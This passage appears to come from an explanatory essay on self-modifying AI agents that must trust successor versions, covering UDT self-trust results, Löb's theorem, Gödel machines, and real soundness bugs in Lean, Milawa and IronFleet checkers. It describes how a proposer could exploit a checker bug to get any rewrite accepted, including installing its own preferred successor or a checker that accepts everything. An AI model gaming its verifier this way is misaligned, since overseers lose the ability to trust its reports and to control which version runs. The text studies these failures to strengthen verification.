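The result for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. Any policy that includes a self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because an agent that fixes its entire policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

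UDT 1.0 has to rely on decisions it hasn't made yet, and this can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again, this time knowing that it is the second try. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *q*, then green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It will press red whenever *q* is below one third, even though green twice is the best outcome, so it would gain by modifying itself.

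To rule out cases like this, Demski and colleagues' main theorem makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action has the same value as taking that action without being forced |
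| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values a later choice that it leaves to maximisation at least as highly as if it already knew the best choice |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action which looks best by itself is also best in combination with the best earlier one |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will decide by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will decide |

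The proof shows that a self-modification is worth no more than the best action that leaves the code alone. Fairness implies that forcing a later action is worth no more than the best combination of an unforced present action and a later one. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent expects at least that much value if it leaves the later choice to maximisation. Coordination implies that this choice is the one UDT 1.0 would make. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so it can expect this value without modifying itself.

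This respects the Vingean principle, since the agent approves its later decisions without knowing what they will be. Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agents also keep their goals, but the theorem that shows this assumes an agent can predict what its successor would do.

The assumptions leave large gaps. Demski and colleagues point out many of them and call their results sketches. A self-modification that affects one observation is very different from replacing a proof searcher, which could change the response to nearly every observation. Faith in joint argmax is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, so it needs a theory of self-referential probability. The one by Christiano and his co-authors isn't computable in practice. Finally, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't *strictly*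 prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so if the modification and the unmodified code have equal value.

An agent with limited computing time is also uncertain about mathematics, including the results of its own future calculations. The most developed theory of this uncertainty is logical induction, in which a program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to ask what the program would have committed to at the start. Demski and colleagues conjecture that UDT 1.0 would work in this setting under some extra conditions, but they have not yet proved it.

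### If the top level can't change

Researchers disagree about whether this problem matters for a system with a fixed top level. In an online discussion of research on tiling, one participant preferred to assume that some level of the learning algorithm never changes, while everything below it can become very powerful, because this should make it easier to argue that the system will keep the properties its designers want. Someone replied that designers don't know how to ensure that learning won't produce parts with their own preferences about self-modification. The top level might then lose control of the system even though its code stays the same. As a precaution, Demski and colleagues want results on self-trust even for systems whose designers think they have ruled out self-modification.

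The participant who gave that reply had nevertheless lost interest in solving the Löbian obstacle, because results about probability seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. MIRI's researchers had expected more carry-over between proofs and probability. A review on the website of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy summarised their view as "whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoners", though a comment beside it objected that this didn't quite capture the view. The procrastination paradox is some evidence for the view, since it reappeared when Christiano and his co-authors replaced proofs with probabilities.

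How much a fixed top level helps depends on what each rewrite has to prove. Suppose a protected checker accepts a rewrite of the delivery robot's route planner only with a proof that every route the new planner can produce stays within the speed limit. No version then has to prove anything about the proofs of later versions, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. Each rewrite meets the condition separately, and the designers, who trust the checker's logic, can conclude that every rewrite in the chain meets it.

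A Gödel machine has to prove more than this. Its target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, and the value of continuing depends on what the machine would accept later. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine can't prove such a comparison. It can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't rule out that further searching would turn up a contradiction, that it would use the contradiction to "prove" any rewrite, and that it would happen to accept the best one. In that case, no rewrite available now could be strictly better than continuing. Protecting the checker doesn't solve this problem, because the machine still has to reason about what the same checker will accept later.

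Their argument is brief and applies most clearly to a machine that could run forever. Schmidhuber's machine has a limited lifetime, so only proofs up to a certain length could ever affect it. A consistent logic can prove that none of its proofs below a given length ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. Checking them one by one is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates of just 1,000 bits. But bounded trust is possible in principle, while unlimited trust is not, and *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that bounded trust would let programs accept some of the successors they now reject. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* similarly requires only that a system approximately trust its successor over a limited period.

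## What a faulty checker does to the chain

A version that trusts its successor's proofs, even within limits, also relies on the program that checks them. A mistake in that program as small as the one in the robot's battery axiom can make every proof in the chain worthless, whereas the axiom error did harm only once a plan depended on it.

### One contradiction proves everything

Suppose a checker's multiplication routine gives 54 for 7 × 8. The ordinary rules of arithmetic still prove that the answer is 56, so the checker accepts both results, and with them 54 = 56 and 0 = 2. It also accepts the usual proof that 0 and 2 are different. From there, any statement *Q* follows in two steps:

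1. Since 0 = 2, the statement "0 = 2 or *Q*" is true.
2. But 0 and 2 are different, so *Q* must be true.

The argument did not depend on what *Q* was, so *Q* could be the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that installs a checker that accepts everything. The 2ε bound on the total loss is then useless, because the proof no longer establishes anything about the successor's value.

Some false theorems do less damage, since Herreshoff's theories prove false theorems and remain consistent. But if a finite calculation can refute a false theorem, a checker that accepts the theorem and handles the calculation correctly will also accept the refutation, which produces a contradiction.

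Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a real bug that the security company found in the proof assistant Lean while trying out an AI code reviewer. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at a very high position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof could use both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

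The fault lay outside Lean's kernel. The proof used `native_decide`, which lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Lean lists this reliance as an extra axiom, so anyone who asked for the proof's axioms would have seen it.

### Meeting a bug and looking for one

A bug like this may do no harm for a long time. If one proof in a trillion triggers it by accident, a chain of a billion rewrites has only a 0.1% chance of triggering it. The estimate fails when a search is rewarded for accepted proofs, because a contradiction is then the most useful thing it could find.

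A proof search can exploit a bug in the checker without any intent to do harm. Schmidhuber's proof searcher gives more time to programs with a higher prior probability, and under the simplest prior, each extra bit of length halves that probability. If a 40-bit program can exploit the bug and the shortest program that produces a valid proof has 60 bits and the same running time, the searcher will reach the exploit about a million times sooner. The same exploit also works for every rewrite, so the searcher doesn't need a separate valid proof for each one.

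The effect of an exploit against the checker depends on the proposer. A blind search would attach the exploit to whatever rewrite it was considering, which would probably break the program and end the chain. A more capable proposer could use the exploit to install the successor it ranks highest. Designers would notice a broken program sooner than one that works well towards the wrong goal.

AI systems have recently proved good at finding such bugs. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight bugs that could make it accept a false theorem. Lean's notice of 22 July (2026) covers one, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI-assisted "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture revealed another. Lean's August release notes (2026) list three more and a possible fourth, and Lean's September release notes (2026) list another three, which Daniel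 Selsam of OpenAI reported with the help of the company's internal models. One of these was in Lean's runtime, and triggering it involved forcing a 32-bit counter to overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

The September notes also raise the minimum version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Arithmetic errors like the wrong answer to 7 × 8 are therefore a real, though rare, risk.

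At least the five bugs with a known AI contribution could be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input or a malicious program, so they pose little risk to mathematicians who check their own work. But a self-modifying system checks proofs from a proposer it has no reason to trust, and that proposer may improve with every round.

### Ten rounds later

Suppose version 0's checker has a single bug that makes it accept a proof of 0 = 2. The bug's effect on version 10 depends on how the chain handles its checkers and on whether any proof has used the bug.

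| Arrangement | If no proof has used the bug | If a proof used it in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every version keeps the original checker | The bug is still there, and every new proposer has another chance to find it | Version 1 could be any program, but the same checker still judges its successors, so one repair covers all later rounds |
| Each version proves a new checker correct under the old one | The bug may have disappeared, or all the checkers may share it | All the later checkers may be worthless, and repairing the original doesn't repair them |
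| Several independent checkers must agree | The bug is still there, but does nothing as long as another checker rejects the proofs that use it | Every other checker must have accepted the proof too, and all of them may need repair |

### Keeping the original checker

The first row assumes that no rewrite can change the checker. A Gödel machine's *switchprog* can overwrite nearly everything, so a contradiction would also let the machine "prove" that it is better off without a checker. Designers would have to put the checker in a protected layer, as Wu and colleagues do with their statistical test. Designers who also keep every accepted proof can repair a bug when someone finds it, recheck the old proofs and see which round went wrong.

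*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* describes a system with a protected checker. Its agent uses a language model to write Lean proofs and can rewrite its own workflow, prompts and tools. A fixed runtime ignores the agent's reports of success and rechecks each finished proof with a fixed copy of Lean 4.30.0. It rejects proofs that have placeholders in place of missing steps, or that contain top-level commands that could replace the theorem with a different one. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of its workspace, and the runtime undoes or rejects any change to the runtime's own files.

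After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems that the system hadn't used for selection, compared with 12.7% for the initial agent. During this run, the system replaced problems that the agents had mastered, often with harder ones. In a second run with a fixed set of problems, the better of the two agents tested reached 32.0%.

Progress was uneven, with one agent from generation 2 solving 38.9% and one from generation 9 solving only 11.9%, less than the initial agent. Lean didn't check the changes to the agent, so the fixed checker couldn't prevent this decline. Each condition had only one run, so luck may explain some of the difference between conditions.

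The most successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, in effect searching for anything that Lean would accept. Later agents also learned to try `native_decide` early. The runtime's listed bans don't include `native_decide`, and Lean 4.30.0 contains the string bug that Trail of Bits exploited through it. An agent that had used this bug to prove a contradiction could have solved every problem, so the top score of 45.1% suggests that none did. But a frozen copy of Lean would never have received the fix.

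### Proving each new checker correct

In the theorem prover Milawa, ten successive checkers replace the original one. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that its first checker, about 800 lines of code, accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step. A command called `switch` installs a new checker once the current one has accepted a proof of a "fidelity claim":

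*For every proof that the new checker accepts, there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts.*

The replacements are meant to make proofs shorter. One common rearrangement of "or" statements takes eight basic steps. The second checker accepts it as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Each later checker adds more, and the eleventh can carry out whole proof strategies in one step, which makes it a theorem prover itself. Davis and Myreen couldn't go straight from the first checker to the last because the proof would have been too large to construct. Even the proof for the second checker involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 GB.

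The fidelity claim says only that the original checker could have verified the same theorem through a longer proof, not that the theorem is true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The claim also always refers to the original checker, so small discrepancies can't add up from one checker to the next as they can when each version uses a new standard.

A new checker can be faithful to the original even if the original is faulty. If the original accepts 0 = 2, the new checker can accept it too and still be faithful. In Milawa, each new checker still accepts the basic steps, and the second uses the original code to check them, so a bug in that code could survive all ten replacements. The bug could do more damage if it led the original checker to accept a proof of a false fidelity claim. The new checker might then accept formulas that the original wouldn't, and approve a third checker that was even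 worse.

Every later checker therefore depends on the first, which Davis and Myreen verified from outside the chain using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 1,700 lines of code including the first checker, follows that logic. They also proved that the kernel runs correctly on a runtime written for it, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Their final theorem is that Milawa never proves a false statement on this runtime, however anyone uses `switch`.

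The runtime proof matters because the fidelity claim is about a checker's definition in logic, but the computer then runs compiled code. Lean's string bug was a mismatch between the two. Davis and Myreen still have to assume that HOL4 is sound, that their model of the processor's instructions is accurate, that 200 lines of unverified C code allocate memory correctly, and that the hardware works.

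In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a newer checker with a stronger claim than fidelity. The checker, con-leche, is a Lean kernel that the AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. An inherited bug that allowed a contradiction would make this claim false, so if the proof is valid, replacing the old kernel once removes any such bug. The replacement doesn't slow checking either, since con-leche needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

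The official kernel checked that proof, though, and it had most of the eight bugs. In a chain built this way, a proof that exploited such a bug could certify an unsound checker, which could then certify the next. By the tenth checker, every certificate would have passed its check. Repairing the original kernel would reveal the problem only if someone then rechecked the first certificate. There is no sign of such a fault in con-leche's proof, and people can check it with other kernels.

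### Requiring several checkers to agree

If two checkers each have an independent 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, the chance that both accept it is 0.01%. A search through many false proofs can have a much higher chance of finding one that both accept.

The Collatz "refutation" was such a proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, it passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The two programs had unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of a definition, and the proof put an expression there that the old copy of nanoda wrongly accepted. Searching for both bugs takes roughly the sum of the work needed to find each, but the probability that a proof triggers both by accident is the product of two small probabilities.

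Kumar, who published the refutation, thought it was a coincidence that a report of the nanoda bug had appeared shortly before, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A public list of repaired bugs could help a proposer if some of the checkers are out of date.

Separate checkers can also share a fault. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. In September, nanoda accepted a false proof based on another bug in the official kernel.

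Researchers disagree about how useful a second checker is. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He prefers a design in which only the inference rules in a small kernel can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

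De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the Collatz case. The false proof needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's September notes add some support, since nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from one of the official kernel's bugs. People already knew about the bug by then, so this shows that nanoda could block those proofs, but not that it would have revealed the bug.

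The case for storing proofs is stronger for a self-modifying system than Paulson's comparison suggests. A mathematician can prove a theorem again after a bug in the checker is fixed, but a successor accepted on the basis of a false proof may already have changed the rest of the system. Without the stored proof, it may be impossible to tell which version to restore.

Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command runs them all. Two of the four deliberately share an algorithm: con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so using both kernels protects against that kind of error, though not against a mistake in their shared assumptions.

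### Failures around the proof

A verification system can also accept everything even when no contradiction has been proved. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems. Eleven were in the code around the verified part, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

One of the tool bugs was in the program that ran the verifier for a system called IronFleet. The verifier produced one message with the number of errors and a second if its prover had crashed, but the program stopped reading after the first. If the prover crashed, perhaps because it had run out of memory, the first message still reported no errors, and the program built the software. After a crash, the program would approve any code, even code that asserted "false".

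This fault could let a bad rewrite into the chain without a clever proposer. If memory ran out in round 4, the checker would accept any rewrite, even if the proposer had searched honestly for a proof. This would be an independent failure, of the kind that proof was supposed to eliminate. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verifier with statements it should reject. Doing this before each handover could catch a checker that accepts everything, but not one that fails only on a carefully constructed proof.

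The tests of the file-compression program in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* and the results from the distributed systems are both good evidence that verification works on the parts it covers, and that the connections to everything else need testing. The evidence about the checkers themselves is weaker, because Fonseca and colleagues left the core of the verifiers out of their study. Their finding no bugs in the core is therefore little evidence that it has none.

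None of these studies followed a system through repeated proved rewrites. Milawa comes closest, with ten replacement checkers, but its designers planned them all in advance and used another theorem prover to work out the arguments. None of the checkers came from a search for one that would be accepted. Milawa shows that each checker in a series can justify the next in practice, but it does not show that a billion rewrites by increasingly capable proposers would be safe.

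A fault that looks harmless in one version of a program can also cause errors in later versions. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out a request only once if it arrived twice, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it part of the guarantee they had intended. The omission made no difference to the server as written, but a program that rewrites itself to run faster could remove this protection to save time, and the new version would still pass verification.
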